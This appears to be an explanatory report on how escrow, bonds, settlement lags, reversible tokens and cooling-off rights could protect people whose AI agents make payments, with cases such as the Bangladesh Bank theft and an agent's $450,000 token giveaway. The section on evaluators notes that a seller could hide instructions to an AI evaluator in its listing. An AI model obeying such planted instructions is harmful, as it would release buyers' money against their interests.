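Agents can quickly overcommit that pool. Suppose the operator will accept $100,000 of possible refunds for one seller, whose total is already $90,000. If a hundred agents request $1,000 offers at once and the operator checks each separately, every offer passes and the total could reach $190,000. The protocol therefore reserves part of the limit whenever it issues an offer.

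The design is careful and addresses a real gap, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues haven't yet measured a running system. They work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in the first deployment. The protocol also can't use escrow when the seller's hold is shorter than the safety margin, as with an appointment slot held for two minutes.

### What agents' payment records show

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some data on how AI agents pay in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They studied ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating agents on public blockchains. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May, and compared the resulting 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings with x402 payments.

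On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, 669 of 122,798 ratings (about 0.5%) contained an identifier for an x402 payment. In 668 of those cases, the money had gone into a single escrow contract. This isn't evidence that agents prefer escrow, because so few ratings had an identifier and the contract belongs to a marketplace protocol from the company Virtuals, which routes every job on the protocol through that contract.

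The direct payments were small. Among agents on Base with at least one traceable direct payment, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These figures are undercounts because the researchers excluded payments to wallets shared by several agents. They are consistent with agents using instant payment for cheap services, but they can't show whether escrow reduced losses or disputes.

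Escrow also made the payments harder to trace. Each deposit went to the same shared contract with no job number attached, and the contract later paid addresses that none of the agents had declared as their own. Xiong and colleagues therefore couldn't match an escrowed payment to the agent that earned it. Without that match, a payment record can't show that a rating came from a real customer.

The ratings need such a check. Posting a rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027, and a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average score above 90 out of 100. The researchers traced which accounts had first funded the reviewers and flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated. An agent that buys from a stranger based on these scores has very little protection, so it has more reason to have its money held until the stranger delivers.

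### Who decides that the seller delivered?

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow holder and the court at once, so two agents need to trust only its code and the blockchain. In Xu's example, one agent pays another for a computation, and the contract releases the money after checking a cryptographic proof that the work is complete.

This works when a program can check the condition. But no cryptographic proof shows that a hotel room is quiet or a report is good, so an evaluator has to look at the result and tell the contract whether to release the money. In Virtuals' protocol, the evaluators are AI agents. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in March 2026, gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that evaluator agents make it possible to trade in subjective work, but also give attackers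 a new target.

When an automated evaluator decides whether to release the money, the guest has to trust the evaluator instead of the seller. The hotel gets paid for passing the evaluator's check, even if the guest is unhappy. If the check relies on the hotel's own description, the hotel can write the description to pass, or even hide instructions to the evaluator in it. An evaluator built on the same AI model as the booking assistant may also misread "quiet" in the same way, so adding more evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes.

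Somebody also has to choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on sellers for business has a reason to favor them, and one that buyers choose has the opposite bias. A person could hear appeals, but that would cost far more than a 70-cent job is worth.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a buyer may know nothing about a particular seller but a good deal about an evaluator that has judged 10,000 jobs. But anyone who finds a way to fool that evaluator can do so on every job it judges.

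The Agentic Settlement Protocol at least makes the parties settle this question beforehand. Each offer specifies who will vouch for delivery and how long the buyer has to object. For freelance work, the money stays in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules. For a job such as a home repair, the seller's own signed statement releases the money, and the buyer might have 72 hours to challenge it.

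For a flight, the operator's connecting software signs a receipt containing the ticket number, and the buyer might have 24 hours to challenge it. The contract stores a fingerprint of the receipt, so nobody can alter it later. But as Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, this proves only that the operator's software reported a ticket at a particular time, not that the airline issued one. A buyer can check with the airline and challenge a false receipt, but a real ticket for the wrong flight would pass this check.

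### When the agent needs the money first

Escrow also fails to protect any of the principal's money that the agent must spend to do the job. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user, Andy, who wants an agent to convert $10 to Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The fee can stay in escrow until Andy has his Canadian dollars, but the $10 is at risk because the agent needs it to make the exchange.

The proposed standard adds an underwriter, who works like an insurer. In the example, Andy pays a premium of 20 cents, the company providing the agent puts up $1 as collateral, and the underwriter covers a failed exchange up to an agreed limit. If Andy's own AI assistant arranged the deal, the money can move once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve, so the assistant and the underwriter can release it without asking Andy. That might be reasonable for $10 with full cover, but it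 leaves out Andy, the only person who knows what he meant the assistant to do.

Some agents do damage without handling money, for instance by deleting the wrong records from a company's database. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that whoever runs the agent should post a bond to pay for such damage. The bond is held in escrow, but the money comes from the agent's side and is released as compensation if something goes wrong.

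Before the agent may act, its operator registers a contract for that type of action. The contract specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair a mistake, which losses count, how to calculate the payment and what evidence a claim needs. In the main example, an agent may delete records from one part of a database. The payment depends on how many records were lost and how long the database was down, up to a maximum of $1,000. The operator locks up $10,000.

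If the agent deletes too much, the system first restores a saved copy, and the bond pays only for any remaining damage. The claimant submits signed records of the damage and the repair, plus a deposit. Anyone can challenge the claim during a set period by also putting up a deposit. If nobody challenges it, the bond pays out. Claims with weaker evidence go to an arbitrator.

The bond excludes some irreversible harms, namely leaked data, damaged reputations and transfers of money that can't be reversed, even if the parties have agreed a maximum payment. Excluding leaks makes sense, because nobody can estimate the harm beforehand. The reason for excluding mistaken payments is less obvious, since the loss is the amount sent. One good reason would be to prevent fraud, since a customer could have the agent "mistakenly" pay an account the customer secretly controls and then claim the bond.

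In tests on a simulated database with deliberate faults, the system reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% (give or take 12.6 percentage points) across ten sets of runs, compared with permission checks and local repair alone. In the most detailed breakdown, uncompensated harm fell by 2,530 units, from 5,000 to 2,470. Payments from the bond accounted for only 1,198 of those units. The other 1,332 were damage that never happened because the system allowed fewer of the risky actions.

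In the simulation, an ordinary escrow company using the same payment rules did exactly as well as a blockchain. The case for using a blockchain therefore depends on whether the parties trust such a company to hold the bond and pay valid claims.

The blockchain version needs people to watch for false claims, and they need a reason to bother. Suppose a claimant deposits b, a challenger deposits the same amount, and checking the claim costs c. The winner takes the loser's deposit. Challenging then pays only if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

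(1 + c/b) / 2

With a deposit of $100 and a checking cost of $10, a challenger needs to be more than 55% sure of winning to expect a profit. If the deposit is also $10, even a challenger who is certain of winning only breaks even, so nobody has a financial reason to check small claims. In the simulation, uncompensated harm rose about fivefold when claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody challenged them.

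A bond can also run short when many failures happen at once. One of ten times the maximum payment covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen, and a fault in one widely used agent could easily cause more than that. The evidence requirements are demanding too. Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran the software on a real database program and two other systems, all on a single machine, but only the operator's own software signed the resulting records. Under the proposal's rules, claims supported only by such records go to an arbitrator instead of being paid automatically.

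## Settlement lags: the time between agreeing and finally paying

When an investor buys shares on an American exchange on a Monday, the shares and the money usually change hands on Tuesday. This settlement lag exists because brokers and clearing houses need time to process the trade. They find some mistakes along the way, although the lag, unlike escrow, was not designed as a safeguard.

The investor can't use the lag to change her mind, because the trade binds both sides as soon as it happens. A rule adopted by the American market regulator, the SEC (2023), normally requires payment and delivery by the first business day after the trade.

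### What happens after a share trade

Suppose the investor wanted 100 shares at $50. After the trade, her broker sends a confirmation that lists the shares, quantity, total price and settlement date. The SEC (2022) explains in its proposal for the one-day rule that a small investor generally reviews the confirmation and contacts the broker to correct any errors.

A pension fund has more to check, because its adviser may place one large order for several clients and then divide the shares among them (*allocation*). The broker and the fund compare their records of the trade (*matching*), and the fund or its bank agrees to the details (*affirmation*). If the broker recorded 10,000 shares and the fund recorded 1,000, they find the difference before any money moves.

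Meanwhile, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. In the United States this is a subsidiary of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). The clearing house offsets each broker's purchases against its sales, which is called *netting*. If a broker's customers buy 10,000 shares of a company in a day and sell 9,400, the broker receives only the remaining 600. Finally, DTCC's depository moves the shares between accounts against payment, so neither side has to hand over its part first and trust the other to follow.

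Matching and affirmation catch disagreements between two records of a trade, but not a bad order that both sides recorded correctly. Say the investor's account shows 1,000 shares instead of 100. If the broker mistyped the order, the broker normally takes the extra 900 and bears any loss, while the seller keeps the sale. If the investor's own AI agent ordered 1,000, every record agrees and she owns 1,000 shares. She can sell 900 of them before settlement, but if the price has fallen by 2% she loses $900 plus fees. That second trade is compensation and not reversal. (Exchanges do cancel some obviously mistaken trades, but under separate rules.)

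### From five days to one

American shares settled in one day in the 1920s. As trading grew, clerks couldn't process the paper that fast, and by 1968 five days had become the norm in many markets, according to the settlement company Euroclear. After the 1987 crash, regulators began to shorten the cycle. The SEC adopted a three-day rule in 1993, then moved to two days in September 2017 and one day on 28 May 2024.

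The main reason is that prices move while a trade waits. If a seller goes bankrupt before delivering, the buyer has to buy the shares elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. A common rule of thumb is that the typical price movement over *t* days is

σ√t

where σ is the typical movement in one day. It grows with the square root because a rise on one day often offsets a fall on another. A share that typically moves 2% in a day therefore moves about 2.8% over two days, not 4%. On a $10,000 purchase, cutting the lag from two days to one reduces the typical movement from $283 to $200. That is a cut of about 30%, as Van Cauwenberge (2024), in *Shortening the settlement cycle in European securities markets*, points out, and not the 50% one might expect from halving the time. The rule assumes that price changes follow a normal distribution, which understates how often markets crash.

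The clearing house takes on this risk and makes its members pay into a fund to cover it. In the first days after the change, the fund was 29% below its average for the previous quarter, according to Markets Media's *T+1 Fail Rates Lower than May Average for T+2 Settlements* (2024). The square-root rule predicts almost exactly that fall, but the match is partly luck, because the fund's size also depends on what members trade and how volatile markets are. By September, DTCC (2024) put the average fall at 23%, from $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion.

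The worry was that a shorter lag would leave firms too little time to correct errors. Halving the lag cuts the working hours in it by more than half, because much of the remaining time is overnight. Van Cauwenberge notes that the European industry estimated the loss of effective processing time at about 80%. Market participants expected the share of trades that fail to settle on time to rise from 2.9% to 4.1%, according to Reuters' *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement* (2024).

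This didn't happen. DTCC's figures for trades that go through its netting system have hardly changed, and firms now do their checking much earlier.

| | Before the change | Soon after | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netted trades that failed to settle on time | 2.01% (May 2024 average) | 2.12% (July 2024) | 2.14% |
| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 73% (January 2024) | nearly 95% | 94.80% |

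The April 2026 figures come from DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers*, which uses a higher "before" figure for affirmation, 88.39%. This is probably because firms improved as the deadline approached. DTCC had already counted 83.5% in April 2024, a month before the change. Firms now had less time to correct errors, but they cut the time they took to notice a discrepancy by at least as much. An official task force predicted something like this in 1992, arguing that a shorter cycle would reveal problems before they could spread.

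Still, the rate of failed settlements is a poor measure of mistaken trades. Settlements in Europe fail most often because the seller doesn't have the shares ready, according to *CSDR and T+1 Forces a Settlement Re-Think* by SIX, the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange. A trade in the wrong share can settle on time. DTCC's rates show that firms can process trades in a day, but not how many unwanted trades they used to catch on the second day.

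The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to next-day settlement, as the United States has done, on 11 October 2027. Europe may find the change harder because it has many more separate settlement systems. But large firms are already confirming trades faster. In the ten busiest European markets, firms on DTCC's matching platform agreed the details of 98% of share trades on the same day in early 2026, up from 92% in 2024, according to the company's *We are eighteen months out*.

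### What same-day or instant settlement would remove

Netting could continue under same-day settlement if the clearing house offset all the trades at the end of the day. But in the SEC's 2022 account, American exchanges close at 4 p.m. and the Federal Reserve system that moves the money closes at 6:30 p.m. Work that now continues overnight, along with any corrections, would have to fit into those two and a half hours.

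Instant settlement would go further and settle each trade separately. The broker in the earlier example receives 600 shares at $50 after netting, so it needs $30,000. Without netting, it would need $500,000 if all its purchases came before its sales. The difference is much larger across the whole market. DTCC reported a netting rate of 98.65% for April 2026. On its busiest day of 2025 by value, DTCC cleared trades worth $5.55 trillion, and netting at that rate would leave about $75 billion to pay.

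In return, nobody would have to worry about the other side going bankrupt before delivering. DTCC argues that same-day settlement is "not simply the next step", though it has an interest in saying so because netting is its business. But the SEC also concluded in 2022 that the market couldn't adopt real-time settlement without fundamental changes, largely because of netting.

There would be no time between the trade and final payment to compare records and correct errors, so brokers would have to do all their checking before the trade. An AI agent's mistaken purchase of 1,000 shares could settle before the confirmation reached the investor's phone. She would be little worse off than today, though, because the one-day lag doesn't let her cancel that purchase either.

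### Payments: from returnable to final in seconds

Payment systems differ more widely in how long they leave for corrections.

| Payment | When it settles | How the sender might get the money back |
|---|---|---|
| US wire transfer (Fedwire) | As soon as the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank | Ask the receiving bank to return it |
| US batch payment (ACH) | In a batch, often the next business day | Reverse certain errors within five banking days |
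| Euro instant transfer | Within ten seconds, at any hour | Ask the payee's bank to return it |

Wire transfers are final because recipients need to rely on them. A seller who hands over a house in exchange for a wire doesn't want the buyer to be able to recall the payment the next morning.

Payments are easier to reverse on ACH, the American network that carries most salaries and many bills. A company can send a reversal if it pays its staff twice, pays the wrong amount or uses the wrong account, but not if it changes its mind. The reversal may also fail if the recipient has emptied the account. Consumers have longer, about 60 days, to get their bank to return a withdrawal they didn't authorise. That may not help with an AI agent's mistake if, as Goodwin suggests, handing over credentials already counts as authorisation.

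Instant payments remove almost all of the lag, so regulators have added safeguards to replace it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers and compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the customer approves a transfer. The customer sees whether the names match, nearly match or don't match, and can still go ahead. If the money goes to the wrong account because the bank skipped the check, the bank has to refund the customer.

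A name check would help a traveller whose assistant copied the hotel's account number from a fraudulent email. It wouldn't help with the basement room, because the name and the account both belong to the hotel. The check also relies on a person reading the result. If an AI agent makes the payment, the agent's software has to pass the warning to its principal or treat a mismatch as a reason to stop.

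Britain has restored some of the lag for suspicious payments. Banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, though most arrive in seconds. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours beyond that deadline. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded or deceived the payer, and must need more time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, and it must cover any interest or charges that result.

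This rule is well targeted because it delays only the few payments that look wrong, and it gives the bank a reason to use the delay for a phone call. (Separate rules decide when banks must reimburse fraud victims.) But it covers only deception, so the bank has no grounds to wait when an AI agent honestly misreads its instructions. Even if the rule covered such mistakes, an ordinary payment to a real hotel would hardly look suspicious.

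### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how much depends on who is checking during a lag, because the same fraud got past some checks but not others.

On the evening of Thursday 4 February, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's reserves. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for review. The hold was partly accidental, because several orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company on a sanctions list.

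One of the five payments sent $20 million towards Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" in the name of the recipient, a supposed charity, and an intermediary bank asked about it. Bangladesh got that money back.

The other $81 million reached accounts in Manila. The hackers had disabled the printer that normally recorded transfers, and Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, so staff there didn't understand what had happened until Saturday. By then the New York Fed had closed for the weekend. Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the payments reached Manila on Monday, a public holiday for the Lunar New Year. Much of the money was still at the Manila bank on Tuesday morning, but the branch released it that day, and most of it disappeared into casinos. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million later that year.

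There were about four days in which somebody could have frozen the $81 million. The victims didn't notice the theft for the first two, and most of the remaining time fell on a weekend and a holiday, which left very little time when the right people were at work. The hackers seem to have chosen their dates with this in mind.

The checks that did work were a sanctions filter designed to catch something else and a clerk who noticed a spelling error. Relying on either would be unwise, and an AI agent's honest mistake is less likely to contain a spelling error.

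### Waiting periods on blockchains

No bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, and a confirmed transfer is usually permanent, so developers have built waiting periods into some of the programs that hold the money. The most famous of these waiting periods was designed for another purpose, but it made possible the most disputed reversal in cryptocurrency's history.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it raised ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million. Investors who wanted to leave could split off into a new "child" fund and take their share. The contract sent the ether before it updated the investor's balance, so on 17 June an attacker used a program to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the contract recorded the first payment. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

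But the ether had gone into a child fund, where the DAO's rules kept it for about four weeks. The attacker couldn't sell it, and everyone could see where it was. Ethereum's developers and users spent that time arguing over what to do. They first considered a change to freeze the ether, but dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use the change to overload the network. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

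Supporters thought it absurd to let a thief keep the money when they could easily return it. Opponents said the attacker had only done what the contract allowed, and that nobody could trust a ledger that a majority might rewrite. Some of them kept running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

The waiting period kept the stolen ether in one place long enough for thousands of people to reach a decision, though it gave nobody a right to reverse the theft. The decision took nearly five weeks and split the network. Few mistakes justify that much effort, and nobody will rewrite Ethereum to recover $500 that an AI agent sent to the wrong address.

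Many smart contracts include a deliberate delay, called a *timelock*. After someone announces a change or a withdrawal, the contract waits for a fixed time, often a day or two, before carrying it out. Users who dislike a change can take their money out first, and in some designs the holder of a second key can cancel the change or withdrawal.

In September 2021, users of the lending program Compound approved an update after a public process that took about a week, including a two-day timelock. Nobody noticed in time that the update contained a bug, which made Compound hand out far too many of its tokens and put about $80 million at risk. The developers quickly understood the problem but couldn't stop it, because the fix had to go through the same process as any other change. A timelock delays corrections as well as mistakes, so it needs an emergency stop, and users then have to trust whoever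 controls that stop.

### Tokens that can go back

Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, proposed building a reversal period into the token itself. ERC-20R is a version of ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, in which each transfer can be reversed for a limited time, such as four days.

A victim who wants a transfer reversed first posts evidence and a deposit. A panel of judges decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. Both sides then present their case, which may take weeks or months, and the judges either send the tokens back or release them. The judges must order the freeze within four days of the transfer, but the trial can run longer. If they take two days to decide on the freeze, the victim has only two days to notice the loss and ask for one.

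ERC-20R requires evidence to reverse a payment, unlike an earlier design that let the sender recall a payment at any time for 30 days. Under that design, a customer could pay for a job, wait until it was finished and take the money back on day 28. Sellers would have been foolish to accept what was in effect a right for customers to change their minds.

A thief can move stolen tokens before the judges act, so ERC-20R has to trace where the tokens go. Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens, keeps 50 and sends 25 to each of two other accounts. The contract freezes 50 in the thief's account and 25 in each of the others, even if one belongs to an honest exchange. This protects the victim partly at the expense of people who did nothing wrong.

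It also makes the tokens harder to spend. Someone who swaps ordinary ether for ERC-20R tokens could lose the tokens in a dispute and be unable to recover the ether. A careful trader would accept only tokens that had been in the other party's account for four days. Traders can swap two reversible tokens immediately, since each side can ask to reverse its own half. Wang and colleagues conclude that "reversibility is viral", because once a few important tokens become reversible, issuers of other tokens have a reason to follow. The same logic could equally keep the first reversible token from catching on.

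A follow-up, *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023), addresses this with a pool that charges a fee to swap unsettled tokens for ordinary ones. The pool then bears the risk of a dispute. If judges reverse one unsettled token in a thousand, the pool needs to charge at least 0.1% to break even.

It is difficult to predict which transfers will be reversed. The paper compares ERC-20R with optimistic rollups, networks that process transactions outside Ethereum's main chain and give anyone seven days to challenge them. Traders can safely ignore that delay if they recheck the transactions themselves, because a challenge can succeed only if the calculation was wrong. With ERC-20R, they cannot calculate whether a token's previous owner is about to tell a panel of judges that it was stolen or sent by mistake.

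ERC-20R remains a prototype, and newer proposals give more control to a company or a named arbiter. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published a Refund Protocol in 2025 that holds a payment in a smart contract while an arbiter can still order a refund. This is closer to escrow than to a reversible token. In September 2025, Circle's president told the *Financial Times* that the company was also looking at ways to reverse fraudulent payments while keeping settlement final, two aims that are hard to combine. Several stablecoin issuers can already freeze tokens, which leaves the decision to the issuer. They use this power mainly against crime and would be unlikely to help a user whose agent bought the wrong thing.

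### An AI agent's $450,000 mistake

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own wallet and social media account, mistakenly gave away cryptocurrency tokens with a market value of roughly $450,000. Its developer, Nik Pash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Strangers had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent had a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth and sending them to people who begged for money online. Then a software error crashed its session, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but lost track of the tokens it already owned.

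A man then asked for about $320, with a story about an uncle who had tetanus. The agent bought roughly that amount of tokens, checked its balance and saw 52 million. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

The recipient doesn't appear to have returned anything. The transfer was irreversible, according to Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026), and the recipient sold some of the tokens for tens of thousands of euros. He couldn't have sold them all at the market price because there were too few buyers, so the loss in real money was well below $450,000. Infobae put the value at about €200,000, while the summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000.

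Pash reports that the wallet soon held over $300,000 again, because the story had made the token popular and the agent earned a fee on every trade. This was a windfall, not a reversal, and a company whose agent mistakenly sends away its payroll shouldn't expect the same luck. Pash benefited from the publicity, so his cheerful account of the recovery deserves some caution, but his explanation of the error is detailed and doesn't flatter him.

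A limit on each payment would have been the simplest protection, since the agent meant to send about $300. A timelock on large transfers might also have worked, but only if it alerted a person. The agent had checked its balance and drawn the wrong conclusion, so another hour would probably have changed nothing. Pash found out when strangers began tagging him online, and by then the tokens were gone.

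## Cooling-off rights: cancelling without giving a reason

A cooling-off right lets the buyer cancel a binding contract within a fixed period just because they have changed their mind. Neither side can do this during a settlement lag. The right can help a principal whose agent misread the instructions, but it covers only certain purchases, and the traveller in the basement room couldn't use any of the three main versions.

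| | US doorstep sales | US loans secured on a home | EU distance sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three business days | Three business days | 14 days |
| What starts the clock | The sale | The signing, the notice or the loan disclosures, whichever comes last | Delivery for goods, agreement for most services |
| If the buyer wasn't told | No set extension | Up to three years | Up to 12 months longer |
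| Who pays to undo it | Seller | Lender | Buyer usually pays return postage |

### Doorsteps, home loans and online shops

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, adopted its cooling-off rule for doorstep sales in 1972. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes the complaints behind it. Householders couldn't walk away from a salesman as they could in a shop. They had to ask him to leave, and some signed just to get rid of him.

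The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) sets the current minimum sale at $25 in the buyer's home and $130 in temporary places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds. The seller must tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel and hand over two copies of a cancellation form. If the buyer cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund the money, and must collect the goods or pay for their return.

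An FTC leaflet (2019) lists exclusions from the rule, including real estate, insurance, securities and goods the buyer needs for an emergency. The agency also interprets the rule as excluding sales made entirely online. An American whose AI agent buys from a website therefore has no right to cancel under it and depends on whatever returns policy the shop offers.

The home-loan rule protects people who borrow against the home they live in. It doesn't cover a loan to buy that home, according to the eCFR's *Right of rescission*, the official online text of the regulation. Saturdays count as business days, so in an example from the CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, a borrower who has all the paperwork and signs on Friday 1 June can cancel until midnight on Tuesday 5 June.

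The lender can't pay out the loan before then, except into escrow, so there is almost nothing to reverse if the borrower cancels. A borrower who cancels owes nothing, not even interest, and the lender has 20 days to return any fees. Borrowers can give up the right only in a genuine financial emergency, which they must describe in a signed statement. The rule bans printed forms for this, so a lender can't include a standard waiver in the loan papers.

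If the lender never supplies the notice or the main disclosures, the borrower has up to three years to cancel. Larry and Cheryle Jesinoski borrowed $611,000 in February 2007 and sent the lender a cancellation letter exactly three years later. The bank refused to accept the letter, and the couple sued a year and a day after sending it. Lower courts said they should have sued within the three years. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Jesinoski v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2015), holding that written notice to the lender is enough. The couple still lost in 2018, when an appeals court held that they hadn't rebutted a form they had signed acknowledging that they received the notices.

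The EU right is much broader, covering most things consumers buy online, by phone or by post. For goods, the 14 days run from the day the buyer, or someone the buyer has named, receives them. For personal pensions, the period is 30 days. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right, the period can last a year and two weeks, according to *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) from ECC-Net, the EU's network of consumer advice centres.

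The exclusions mostly protect sellers who couldn't resell what comes back. They cover made-to-measure goods, food that spoils, and hotel rooms, hire cars and leisure events booked for particular dates. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the made-to-measure exclusion stopped the buyer of a fitted kitchen from withdrawing even if the maker hadn't started work. In 2019 it had ruled that a man could return a mattress he had unwrapped, because the seller could clean it and sell it again, as with clothes that someone has tried on.

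A seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days, but may hold the refund until the goods or proof of posting arrives. The buyer normally pays to send the goods back. The buyer also pays for any value the goods lose through more handling than it takes to check them, such as wearing a jacket to a wedding rather than just trying it on.

### When withdrawal is worth its cost

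Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, analyse the right as a trade-off. Buyers learn about a product by having it, but the product loses value while they do. Withdrawal makes economic sense when the learning is worth more than the loss.

Suppose a jacket costs an online shop €60 to supply. From the photograph, the buyer has a 70% chance of liking it, in which case it's worth €140 to her. Otherwise it's worth €20. Without a right to withdraw, she keeps it either way, and the average gain from the sale is

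0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 20 − 60 = €44

Now suppose she can send it back. A returned jacket is worth only €45 to the shop, and return postage costs €5, so a return recovers €40. The average gain becomes

0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 40 − 60 = €50

The right adds €6 of value per order, because an unwanted jacket is worth €40 back at the shop and only €20 in the buyer's wardrobe. If the product lost most of its value when opened, so that a return recovered only €10, the right would destroy €3 of value per order.

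This calculation assumes that she returns the jacket only when it is worth more to the shop than to her. But she decides by comparing its value to her with her refund. If the price is €100 and she values the jacket at €80, she will return it to get back €95 after postage, even though the shop recovers far less than €80. A full refund therefore encourages too many returns.

The shop in this example loses €15 on each returned jacket. If customers return three out of ten, it needs about €6.40 more on each of the seven they keep to cover the loss, so customers who never return anything also help pay for returns. Ben-Shahar and Posner defend the right "at least, as a default rule", which a buyer and seller could agree to drop. EU law doesn't allow this, so a shop can't offer a lower price to customers who give up the right, as a hotel can with its non-refundable rate. This costs confident shoppers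 money, but if sellers could ask for a waiver, many would probably put one in the small print.

Some buyers also abuse the right, for example by wearing a dress once and sending it back. An American retail survey that Sovern cites put fraud at 3.4% of all returns in 2012, though retailers can't easily tell a worn dress from one that didn't fit.

Other buyers don't cancel when they should because they have grown attached to what they bought. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. Of those given mugs, 89% kept them, and 90% of those given chocolate kept it. If ownership made no difference, the two figures should have added up to about 100%. Even a restaurant coupon made people prefer the restaurant. A buyer who signs because she can cancel later may therefore grow attached to her purchase within two days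 and decide to keep it.

In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison reports similar findings from research at Deakin University in Australia. Customers with a cooling-off period stuck with their choice even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Asking buyers to confirm their choice may therefore protect them better than relying on them to cancel.

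### How often buyers cancel

Sovern's study is the main evidence on how often Americans use cooling-off rights. In 2010 his assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers the written notice. Among them, 35% said that customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more.

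These are the sellers' own estimates, and the one business in nine that agreed to talk may have been more honest than the rest. Of the 200 businesses, 175 were home improvement contractors and the other 25 were gyms. Sovern couldn't survey businesses that sell only door to door because so few still exist.

But two surveys for the FTC found much the same in 1981, when doorstep selling was common. In one, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned had used the rule to cancel, though many had bought something it covered. The other asked 100 executives of direct-selling companies, who estimated that customers cancelled an average of 0.3% of contracts.

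Sovern's survey suggests that some buyers would have cancelled had they known they could. Of the sellers who never mentioned the right aloud, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who did mention it. One seller explained not mentioning it by saying that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose for themselves whether to mention the right, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap gives some reason to doubt that the right works so well that nobody needs to use it. Sovern raises that possibility in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), since sellers who know that buyers can back out may offer better deals.

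Timing matters at least as much. In the 1981 consumer survey, about 82% of buyers received the goods after the three days had run out, so for them *n*, the
time it takes to notice a problem in the earlier inequality, was already longer than the window. Politeness played a part too. Of the two dozen or so unhappy buyers who did nothing, about a quarter said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

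European online shoppers return purchases much more often. Researchers at the University of Bamberg estimated that Germans sent back roughly one parcel in four in 2021, and the fashion retailer Zalando has said that customers return about half of what they order. Some of those returns involve faulty goods, and many are made under a shop's own policy, which may allow more than 14 days. It is also easier to return a coat than to cancel a half-built kitchen extension, so the gap isn't due to the law alone.

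The contrast is still too large for national character to explain. European shoppers already have the product when the cancellation period starts, often find a return label in the box, and never have to face a salesman. American shoppers also return things when it's that easy. Sovern cites a figure of 8.8% of all retail sales returned in 2012.

The right cost American sellers correspondingly little. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question said it had cost them nothing or very little. This result is reassuring only for a right that hardly anyone uses, so a European fashion shop can't use it to decide what to charge.

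### The withdrawal button

Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function, usually called the withdrawal button, on the website or app where the consumer bought the product. Before that, consumers had to find a form or write an email to withdraw. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the requirements in its *EU Consumer Protection Law Update*.

The button must read "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available for the whole withdrawal period. It opens a form where consumers give or confirm their name, the contract they are withdrawing from and an address for the reply. They then press a second button, marked "confirm withdrawal", which is meant to prevent accidental withdrawals. The seller must promptly acknowledge the withdrawal, stating its date and time.

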